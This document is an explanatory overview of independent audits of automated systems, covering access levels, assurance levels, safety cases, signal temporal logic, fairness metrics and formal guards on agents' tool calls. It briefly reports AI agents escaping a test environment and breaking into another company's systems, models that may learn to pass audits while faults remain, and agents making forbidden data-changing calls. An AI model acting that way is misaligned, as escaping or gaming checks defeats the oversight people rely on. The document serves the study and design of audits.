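# Independent human audits of automated systems: access, disclosure and formal checks of behaviour

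## What audits, disclosure duties and formal checks each do

In an audit of an automated system, an auditor examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The system might be a program that ranks job applicants, a language model that answers medical questions or the software that brakes a car. Outsiders usually cannot see how such a system works, and often they have only the developer's word that it behaves as it should. An independent audit can give them another source of evidence. Laws can also require the developer to publish facts about the system, and engineers can check its behaviour against a precisely written rule.

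These methods are long established in other industries but fairly new in artificial intelligence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Findings, statements and rules

An examination needs criteria to count as an audit. The international quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, whose wording the European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in its *Audit* entry, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the criteria. Someone who spends an afternoon provoking a chatbot and posts the worst answers may well have done the public a service, but this isn't an audit because there is no standard to compare the answers against. A good audit lets the public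 learn what an outsider found when examining the organisation, which is called the auditee.

A disclosure duty requires a developer or operator to publish or report specified facts, so what it provides is the company's own account. American carmakers, for example, must state the fuel economy of their vehicles. The manufacturers supply these figures, so somebody still has to check them, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency does so through its own audits. Disclosure duties also help auditors by putting checkable claims on the record. An auditor who can only check a company's claims has little to do if the company claims nothing beyond "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from Brundage and colleagues. Audits in turn add to disclosure, because auditors can read material that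 is too sensitive to publish and report a conclusion about it.

A formal check starts from a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough that a given run of the system either meets it or does not. For example, "whenever the sensors report an obstacle in the lane, full braking begins within 0.3 seconds" is precise enough, but "the car should brake safely" is too vague. Engineers can write the precise version in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the system and the specification itself do what people want in the real setting. The NASA Systems Engineering Handbook ties verification to the "shall" statements in a product's requirements, and validation to the product's purpose in the environment where people will use it. Both can use the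 same methods (test, analysis, inspection or demonstration), which is probably why people confuse them.

A car can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose its specification requires it to brake within 0.3 seconds whenever the sensors report an obstacle, and it always does, but at night the sensors often miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. The car still meets its specification, because the specification covers only the obstacles that the sensors report.

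Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Engineers use the word more narrowly, always in reference to a specification.

### A hiring model and a braking car

Suppose an employer buys a program that reads job applications and decides which go forward to a recruiter. It is an informational system, meaning that its output is information or a decision: a score, a ranking, a piece of text. An obvious worry is that it treats men and women differently, and there is a standard way to put a number on that. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

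gap = | average of f(x) over group 1 − average of f(x) over group 0 |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for applicant x. If the program passes 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the gap is 0.08, which violates a specification that caps the gap at 0.05. Because the gap compares averages, it can't be calculated from a single decision. The "run" that meets or breaks the rule is the program's processing of a whole pool of applicants.

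Another version of the rule could require that two applications identical except for the applicant's sex always get the same result. A model that is not given the applicant's sex automatically satisfies this rule, but it may still show a large gap between men and women, for instance because it marks down career breaks and more women than men have them. Neither rule is the correct formalisation of "fair". Verification cannot settle which one the employer, the applicants or the law should want, because that is a question for validation.

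An auditor of the hiring model would run applications through it and compare the results by group. With more access, the auditor would also examine the model's training data and ask recruiters how much weight they give to its output. A disclosure rule would require the employer to disclose that it uses such a tool and how the tool performs. New York City's Local Law 144 combines audit and disclosure. As Cen and Alur describe it, an independent auditor must test a hiring tool for bias before its first use and every year afterward, and a summary must be public, with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. A formal check would try to establish, by proof or by a large enough sample, whether the model follows one of the written rules.

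Now take a car that brakes by itself when something is in its way. It is a cyberphysical system, one in which software senses and moves physical things. The US standards agency, in NIST's *cyber physical systems* glossary entry, gives a definition in which the computing and the physical parts together determine the behaviour. That second half is a great help to anyone who wants to prove something, since the physics is well understood. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

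vt + v²/2a

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that comes to about 16 metres. On a slippery road that allows a deceleration of only 2, it is about 52. An engineer can therefore prove that the car stops in time for every speed in a given range, provided that the sensors see the obstacle from far enough away and the road is no more slippery than the proof assumes.

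The auditor would drive the car at dummies on a test track, read the control software if the manufacturer allows it, and review crash records. A disclosure rule might require the manufacturer to report crashes in which the braking system was active, or to publish the speeds and weather in which the system works. The formal check is the stopping-distance proof, together with tests of its assumptions.

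The two systems also do harm in different ways. The car harms people directly, when it hits them or when it brakes for nothing and the driver behind runs into it. Each crash happens at a known time and place, and investigators examine it. The hiring model harms applicants through the way an employer uses its output. Each rejected applicant sees only one rejection, which could have many innocent explanations. The pattern shows only when someone compares many cases, and that can take years. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the US government's regular test of face-recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups for many years. When it did, the results showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

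There is no equivalent of the stopping-distance formula for a shortlist of job applicants, or for what people will type into a chatbot. Formal methods don't cover everything a car does either, so cars need auditors too. The formula describes braking, but software similar to a hiring model classifies the shape ahead as a child or a plastic bag. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues consider formal methods especially valuable for specific features that engineers understand well, and add that for highly automated systems the full range of situations is often poorly defined.

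Not every system falls neatly on one side. Goyal and colleagues mention an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents moved nothing physical, but they did damage without anyone acting on their advice.

### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner examines its supplier. For example, an employer might have its own analysts test a hiring program before paying for it. A third-party audit is carried out by an organisation outside that relationship.

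Researchers disagree about what to call an audit by someone the auditee hires. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the effect on human rights of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the European Union's AI law, counts an organisation as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer, so by its definitions this would be a second-party audit. Cen and Alur would call it external, and they reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the auditee did not hire.

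Who chose the auditor, who paid and who controlled publication matter more than an audit's label. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which commissioned an audit from a consulting firm, controlled how the results were released and left conflicting accounts of what the audit had found. A fully independent auditor neither built nor operates the system and has no stake in the result. Whether a firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits can meet the last condition is partly an empirical question, and other industries provide field evidence on it.

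### How much the auditor gets to see

Two auditors with the same criteria can reach very different conclusions if one can only type in questions and the other can inspect the model's internals. Researchers usually describe access as a ladder. The version below follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Its lowest rung is public documents, which Brundage and colleagues include among an auditor's sources.

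| Access | What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Published descriptions of the system, regulatory filings, research papers, user complaints | Comparing the developer's claims with each other and with outside reports |
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs, nothing else | Test sets, matched job applications, attempts by hand to provoke a failure |
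| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | A search for failures that uses those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, study of the internal mechanism, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
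| Internal records and staff interviews | Training data, internal test results, incident reports, board minutes, conversations with employees | Tracing a fault to a decision, learning what the company knew |

An auditor can have the last kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", without having white-box access, or the other way round, so the image of a ladder is slightly misleading at the top. For example, an inspector might interview every engineer on the braking team and never see a line of code. Authors also draw the boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as part of white-box access.

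Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum. It exposes no trade secrets directly, the same test works on different models and after the developer changes its training methods, and what the auditor observes is certainly the system's behaviour. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues stress how much it misses. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since a minimum need not be sufficient. How much more access a company should have to give surely depends on the audit's criteria. To measure the gap in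 the hiring model, an auditor mostly needs many applications to run through it, but ruling out deliberate deception by the developer would take much more access. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves given its access and scope.

### Where the idea comes from

Financial auditing is the most familiar kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues trace its modern form to the nineteenth century, when capital began to cross borders on a new scale, much of it to finance American railroads. It established that an outsider could read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that strangers would rely on. Its weaknesses are also instructive. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting ($27 million) as for auditing ($25 million).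 The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which raised expectations of auditor independence and set up a body to inspect auditors. Financial audits still have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", but much of the public believes that a clean audit means there was no fraud.

Field tests for discrimination grew out of civil-rights work and social science in the second half of the twentieth century. The tester sends an employer or a landlord two applicants who match in every relevant respect except one, such as race, repeats this many times, and compares the responses. The tester doesn't need access to the employer's files or proof of intent. This is effectively black-box testing, and the same method works almost unchanged on a hiring model. The tester can also submit ten thousand applications to a model without the risk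 that a human recruiter will notice the test.

The practice of checking a machine before it carries passengers and investigating it after it fails comes from aviation. Regulators approve new design elements in advance, manufacturers test aircraft in simulation and in flight with human pilots, and operators must report accidents. Flight data recorders preserve a record of the last minutes before an accident, and Falco and colleagues want an equivalent in other automated systems. Commercial flying has an exceptional safety record, but the arrangement depends on who certifies the aircraft. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, according to the figure Brundage and colleagues cite.

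### Kinds of evidence

Much of the writing on audits of automated systems consists of design proposals. Many are well informed about the industry and draw careful analogies with accounting or aviation, but they give reasons to try a design without showing that it works. Formal methods and theory give firmer results. A proof holds for every case it covers, as long as the mathematical model matches the real system. A theorem can also establish that no auditor with a certain kind of access could detect a certain fault.

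In a controlled experiment, the researchers know the right answer beforehand, often because they planted the flaw themselves, so they can score the auditors. But experiments are less realistic than real audits. For example, the models that Goyal and colleagues built to study fairness audits took five numbers as input, fewer than a real application contains. Field data come from actual audits and disclosures, where money and reputations are at stake. They are harder to interpret, because companies that invite auditors in may differ from those that don't, and a rise in reported incidents can mean more incidents or better reporting. Case reports, such as a crash investigation or an account of an audit inside an AI company, give the most detail about how a particular failure happened and who could have caught it. They are poor evidence of how often such failures occur, since most investigations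 begin after something has gone wrong.

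## How an independent audit would be carried out: the main proposals

Two groups of researchers have drawn up detailed plans for independent audits of automated systems, both borrowing heavily from accounting and aviation. Precedents from other fields can show that an arrangement is possible. Financial auditors already examine companies' records, so an AI company can't reasonably claim that no outsider could ever look at its own. Designers can also learn from those fields' mistakes. But an analogy can't show that a practice borrowed from one field will work in another. Nobody knows, for example, how much of aviation's safety record an AI regulator would match by copying only the flight recorders. Falco and colleagues accept that their framework still needs testing on working systems, and Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in their full sense does not exist yet.

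### Risk assessments, recorders and local rules

The 2021 plan by Falco and colleagues mainly concerns systems that can kill people or lose their savings, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and trading software. Its twenty authors include two NASA researchers, a reinsurance specialist and a former chairman of the US board that investigates transport accidents. They want an independent auditor to check three things.

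Before the system goes into use, its developer lists the harms it could cause, how likely and how severe each would be, and what the company has done about them. The list has to cover everyone the system might affect, since developers can overlook some risks. If the system keeps learning after release, the auditor can use the list to see which assumptions are out of date.

The system would keep an audit trail while it runs, modelled on the flight recorder. What it needs to record depends on the industry. A medical device would log every keypress with the time and the sensor readings. Trading firms already log every trade, but may also need to record how the software contributed to each decision. Falco and colleagues want records of near misses as well as accidents, and they want companies to publish the data in anonymous form. That goes further than aviation, where companies disclose individual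 incidents voluntarily and the public sees only an analysis of the totals. A recorder is also of limited use without investigators who can interview witnesses, collect physical evidence and interpret the data. For social robots, Falco and colleagues found neither a standard recorder nor a standard procedure for investigating accidents.

The system must also obey the rules of the place and industry in which it operates. A robot that helps people in their homes might come under both a city's privacy rules and health-care regulations. The proposal would give each industry a national oversight board to settle doubtful cases, and it acknowledges that so many boards would need a lot of resources. Insurers, courts and government agencies would handle enforcement. An insurer could, for example, refuse to cover a fleet of self-driving cars until its operator had passed an audit.

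Auditors would check all this against rules with only two possible answers, compliant or non-compliant. The appeal is that two auditors should reach the same answer, and an auditee can't negotiate a verdict of "mostly compliant". ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) shows what such rules look like. ForHumanity is a non-profit that writes audit criteria, trains auditors and licenses the criteria to auditing firms. Its executive director is one of Falco's co-authors, and Falco is a ForHumanity fellow, so the manual develops the same idea and isn't independent support for it.

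Each of its criteria contains the word "shall", "should" or "may". A "shall" is compulsory. A "should" is a recommendation, and an organisation can satisfy the auditor either by following it or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. A "may" is optional, but the organisation must document its choice with the pros and cons. An organisation can therefore be certified without having followed several of the recommendations.

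### Eight principles and four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues instead set out eight principles for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Audits should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors should assess the company as a whole and state how much assurance they offer. Their access should be deep enough to convince outsiders but secure enough to protect the company. They should keep their conclusions up to date. They should be independent experts, follow a rigorous process that another auditor could repeat, and report the results clearly.

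The audit would cover the whole company because a correct finding about one part can still mislead. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a hiring program treats men and women alike. The seller may have built a special version for its largest customer, which nobody tested. The employer may have changed the passing score since the audit. The program may treat men and women alike on its own, but not when the employer filters applicants for career breaks first. Or the program may be fine, but the applicants' data may be stored on an unprotected server. Brundage and colleagues describe the equivalents of all four at AI companies and call them abstraction errors, because the auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

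The four AI Assurance Levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
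| 2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, the training data, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
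| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

At level 1, auditors can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss anything the company deliberately hid. Some industries wouldn't consider this an audit. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice. They count among its first examples a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs three of the paper's authors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum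 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at level 2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can also detect sloppy work, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore.

Between levels 2 and 3, the main question changes from whether the company has made mistakes to whether it is lying. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat, so level 4 is meant for that case. The authors took the idea for level 4 from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

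In January 2026 the authors expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. These dates are guesses, and the obstacles matter more. One obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to know that the company has left nothing important out, which is very hard to prove when an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Compute accounting, or tracking what the company's chips were used for, would make it harder to hide training runs, but it is technically difficult.

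Another obstacle is that the evidence an auditor most needs is often what would do the most damage if it leaked. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an outsider test a model inside sealed hardware without either side revealing its secrets. They have used it only on small models that Anthropic does not sell. Even if an auditor sees everything, the findings can be out of date the next day. US regulators deal with this by keeping inspectors on site at nuclear plants and the largest banks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI companies.

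### One audit from start to finish

Neither plan was designed specifically for the hiring program in the previous section. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use other people's models, and ForHumanity writes a separate set of criteria for each law. But together they give enough detail to follow one audit from start to finish. Suppose an employer wants its screening program audited against the rule that the pass rates of men and women may differ by no more than 0.05.

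The employer and the auditors first agree on a contract that defines the audit's scope. The employer also pays the auditors, an arrangement whose effects researchers have measured in other industries. ForHumanity lets the audited organisation define the scope, which gives it an opportunity to leave out awkward parts, but asks for a justification of anything omitted and a diagram showing where personal data enter and leave the system. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope if they found something suspicious. For this employer, the scope should run from the moment an applicant uploads a CV to the moment a recruiter sees the shortlist. If it stopped at the program's scores, the auditors would never examine how the employer chose the passing score.

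Next, the two sides agree on the criteria. The 0.05 limit works well as a mandatory requirement (a "shall"), once they have agreed which applications count and over what period. The auditors then write down their questions, their measurements and what would count as a pass before they see any results. This practice, which scientists call pre-registration, prevents anyone from selecting favourable figures afterwards. Auditors of frontier models would find this stage much harder, because nobody has yet produced detailed criteria that everyone accepts.

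The access agreement covers what the auditors may see, how they must store it and who settles disputes. The employer promises not to keep the auditors' test applications or adjust the program to suit them. If the employer withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst, roughly as financial auditors do. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want confidentiality agreements to be public, so that readers know what the auditors may be unable to tell them.

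The auditors then gather evidence. ForHumanity accepts tests, contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals and public statements, but doesn't accept a high-level policy as proof that anyone follows it. The most revealing evidence here would probably be the log of the program's decisions, applicants' complaints and the emails in which someone chose the passing score.

The auditors calculate the gap from a large number of past applications and also submit matched pairs of applications. They repeat some of the employer's own tests to see whether the results match. They also need to confirm that they have the same program that screens real applicants, for example by feeding in last month's applications and comparing the output with the log. They should also spend some time on unscripted attempts to make the program fail, because a fixed set of tests finds only the kinds of fault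 that somebody thought of beforehand.

Interviews show where practice differs from the written rules. The manual may require a recruiter to review every rejection, while recruiters say they have a few seconds for each one and nearly always accept the program's answer. The auditors would also ask the engineers to name who approved the program and to say whether anyone pressed for a quick approval.

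The employer then sees the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors and add missing evidence at fixed points, with its objections on record. Suppose the draft gives a gap of 0.08, and the employer shows that the auditors counted several hundred withdrawn applications as rejections. The auditors should recalculate. The decision is harder if the employer quickly retrains the program, brings the gap down to 0.03 and asks them to publish the new figure. Brundage and colleagues allow companies to fix problems before publication. Manheim and colleagues insist that auditors report a failure even if the company has already repaired it, because a company that relies on the audit to find its faults has already failed to build a safe system. ForHumanity rules out any feedback loop with the auditee, and an organisation that wants advice has to hire someone other than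 its auditor. Publishing both figures seems best, because applicants and everyone else can then see that the program has improved and that the employer hadn't caught the problem itself.

The final report gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. Conclusions are more useful when they are specific. For example, the auditors might conclude, at limited assurance, that version 4 of the program, with a passing score of 70, passed 50% of men and 42% of women among last year's applicants, and so does not comply. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary, which the auditors confirm is fair.

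A new version, a different passing score, a new type of job or a change in who applies could each make a conclusion this specific out of date. A ForHumanity certificate lasts twelve months, but the auditor can withdraw it sooner, for instance after a data breach, a successful lawsuit or a shift in the data the system handles. Brundage and colleagues think a fixed period is too crude for systems that change every few weeks. They would examine a company's management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for faster changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be before a conclusion lapses.

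### Attacking a safety case

From level 2 upwards, auditors also examine the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For the braking car, for example, the claim is that at speeds up to 50 km/h, it stops before it hits anything in its lane. The argument is that the car needs at most 52 metres to stop, even on a slippery road, and that its sensors detect obstacles 60 metres away. The evidence is a set of braking and detection measurements.

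Developers write safety cases to persuade, so an auditor should look for flaws in them. The auditor can check whether the evidence is reliable by repeating the detection tests and asking whether the engineers discarded any failed runs. Reliable evidence may still fail to support the argument. If the engineers measured the 60 metres in daylight, they still need evidence for driving at night. The argument also fails on ice that allows only half the deceleration assumed in the 52-metre figure, because the car would need about 101 metres to stop.

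Other faults are things the developer left out. For example, a cyclist who rides out of a side street 10 metres ahead was never visible at 60 metres. Two sensors that the developer presents as independent safeguards may both fail in heavy rain. The claim can also be too narrow. This one doesn't rule out braking for no reason.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify most or all of a safety case at level 2 and every important part of it at level 3. They also hope that researchers will develop a safety case for an entire company. This will be hard because language models have no measure of safety comparable to a vehicle's stopping distance, and much of the argument has to rest on testers having looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it.

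### Box-ticking and the case for a standards board

The main objection to these proposals is that fixed rules turn an audit into a box-ticking exercise. A company can satisfy every rule and still run a harmful system, and its certificate may add to the harm because customers who see it stop asking questions. Manheim and colleagues use the term "safety-washing" and argue that the current approach to AI standards can be worse than useless.

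Manheim and colleagues argue that standards go out of date too quickly. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Developers had assumed that models which only produce text couldn't do this, and none of their internal audits had tested for it. Fixed tests also leak. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI models. Even a company that doesn't train on such material can spoil the test, for example by choosing the version of its model that happens to score best. Manheim and colleagues also fear that if a developer keeps testing a model against simple audits, the model may learn to pass them while the underlying fault remains.

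Brundage and colleagues share much of this worry. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that people judged by a measure start to work on the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. But they point out that loose rules are also risky, because companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change, with secret tests and auditors who choose their own techniques. ForHumanity keeps its yes-or-no rules but revises them as the law changes, and requires evidence that an organisation carries out its procedures.

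These replies work better for some rules than for others. ForHumanity requires an ethics committee, or an officer with the same duties, but a company can set up a committee that meets regularly and changes nothing. The limit on the gap between men and women is harder to meet without real change, because the employer has to change whom the program passes. Even so, the employer could pass a few more women to the recruiter and reject them at the next stage. A yes-or-no rule is probably most useful when it concerns the outcome for applicants and the auditors are free to check what happens after the point of measurement.

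Audit standards also have to be kept current. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, on which industry, regulators and people affected by AI systems would continually revise the standards. They note that no group is currently responsible for deciding when a standard is obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want a body with more power, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, check whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

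Accounting offers some support for the stronger version. According to Falco and colleagues, the United States had uniform accounting principles from 1973. These didn't prevent the Enron scandal, after which Congress added the power to inspect auditors. A board that only wrote standards would lack that power. Either kind of board could still fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, which employs many of the people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues would give a good share of the seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and would let several governments appoint and remove members.

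## Writing required behaviour as a checkable specification

Before auditors can check an automated system's behaviour, someone has to turn vague requirements such as "the car should brake in good time" into precise rules.

Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have an established procedure for specifying required behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The engineers list the hazards, write requirements that would remove or reduce them, and then write a specification for the software. A requirement is about the world, for example that a car must not hit what is in front of it. The specification is about what the software does with the signals it receives, for example that braking starts within 1 s whenever the gap ahead falls below 10 m. Deriving the specification from the requirement takes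 assumptions about the road, the tyres and other drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby think such assumptions about the environment are often the hardest part of the job and the most likely to contain mistakes.

### "Always", "eventually" and time limits

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if". Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance and speed, so it suits cyberphysical systems.

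| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G[a,b] p | "Always": p holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now |
| F[a,b] p | "Eventually": p holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now |

An operator without time bounds covers the rest of the recording. The braking rule then becomes

G ( gap < 10 → F[0,1] brake )

where the arrow means "if … then". At every moment of the drive, if the gap is under 10 m, the brakes must be on at some moment in the next second. A computer can check a recorded drive against this moment by moment. Suppose the gap first drops below 10 m at 3.0 seconds. If the brakes come on at 3.8 seconds and stay on until the car stops, the run passes. If they come on at 4.3 seconds it fails, because the car did not brake at all between 3.0 and 4.0.

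Even in this short sentence, "falls below 10 m" could mean the instant when the gap crosses 10 m or the whole time it stays under. The formula uses the second meaning. With the first, a car that starts its journey 8 m behind a lorry would never trigger the rule. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of such translations. Their convention is to treat "drops below" as a crossing only if the text explicitly describes a change from one state to the other.

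### How close a run came to breaking the rule

A pass or fail result hides near misses, so STL also has a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. For the rule "the gap stays at least 5 m", the margin at each reading is the gap minus 5 m. Gaps of 12, 9, 7, 5.5 and 8 m leave margins of 7, 4, 2, 0.5 and 3 m. The "always" operator takes the lowest margin, so the run scores +0.5 m. A run whose smallest gap is 4.2 m scores −0.8 m.

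The same method works for longer formulas. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the highest score in its time window. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that "always" is in effect a long "and" over successive moments, and "eventually" a long "or". According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a positive score means that the run meets the rule, and a negative score means that the run breaks it.

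The score helps an auditor allow for sensor error. With a score of +0.5 m, the car kept its distance even if every reading was up to 0.5 m too high. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.6 m, the auditor can't be sure the car kept its distance. The auditor should also ask how often the sensor took a reading, since the gap may have dipped below 5 m between readings.

The distance score doesn't measure duration, so a car that follows at 5.5 m for an hour gets the same score as one that does so for a moment. It doesn't measure spare time either. In the run where the brakes came on at 3.8 seconds, the car had 0.2 seconds left. Engineers use a separate score for such margins, which *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) calls time robustness. Rules that mix quantities also need care, because the lowest of several numbers means little when some are in metres and others in metres per second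 squared.

### Measures of fairness as rules

The hiring rule in the earlier examples caps the difference between two groups' pass rates, which statisticians call the demographic parity gap. Another common measure, the impact ratio, divides the lower pass rate by the higher one. If a program passes 30% of women and 45% of men, the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, counts as evidence of discrimination.

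A program can satisfy one of the two measures and fail the other. The program in the earlier audit passed 42% of women and 50% of men. Its gap of 8 points breaks the employer's 5-point limit, but its ratio of 0.84 satisfies the four-fifths rule. A cap on the gap is a weak rule when few applicants pass. If the program passes 4% of men and 2% of women for a very competitive job, the gap of 2 points is within the limit, but men are twice as likely to pass, and the ratio of 0.5 breaks the four-fifths rule.

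Other definitions of fairness concern the program's mistakes. One requires qualified men to pass at the same rate as qualified women, and unqualified men at the same rate as unqualified women. Another requires that men and women who pass be equally likely to be qualified. In general, a program can't satisfy all of these definitions at once, even though each sounds reasonable.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The program passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex.

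| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The program makes mistakes at identical rates for both groups, but the pass rates differ by 12 points and the impact ratio is 0.76. A woman who passes is also less likely to be qualified than a man who passes. To see that this isn't an accident of the numbers, call the share of qualified people in a group q, the share of qualified applicants who pass s, and the share of unqualified applicants who pass w. Then

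pass rate = s·q + w·(1 − q)

and if s and w are the same for both groups, the gap between their pass rates is

(s − w) × (difference in q)

which here is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. It is zero only if the groups are equally qualified, or if s equals w, in which case the program might as well draw lots. The shares in the last row also differ whenever q does, unless the program never passes an unqualified applicant (or never passes a qualified one).

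An employer that promises "fairness" without saying which definition it means hasn't promised anything an auditor can check. An auditor who reports only the measure on which a program does well would mislead readers, even if every figure were correct.

### Written behaviour and tool calls

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so developers of language models describe the required behaviour in ordinary language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. To check a model against such a document, testers give the document and a transcript to a grader, usually another language model, and ask whether the behaviour complied. The document alone isn't a specification in the strict sense, because a different grader, or the same one on another day, may reach a different verdict on the same transcript.

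Rules can be stricter when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling software tools. A tool call such as "refund order 512 to this card" has a name and a few definite values, so a separate program can intercept and check it before it runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a guard in *LEANGUARD*. It allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check produces an error. Because the guard must decide before the call runs, its temporal operators refer to the past. "Once" means that something has happened earlier, and "since" means that a condition has held ever since some event. A shop can therefore require that the customer has already confirmed this exact exchange.

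Sankar and colleagues tested the guard on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, using five language models of different sizes. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed customers' data and broke the formal rules. With the guard they made none, because the guard blocks every call the rules forbid. A language model also graded the transcripts against the companies' full written policies, which contain more than the formal rules. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining cases may be breaches of policies that nobody had formalised, and some may be the grader's mistakes. The grader was one of the five models under test, so it also graded its own conversations.

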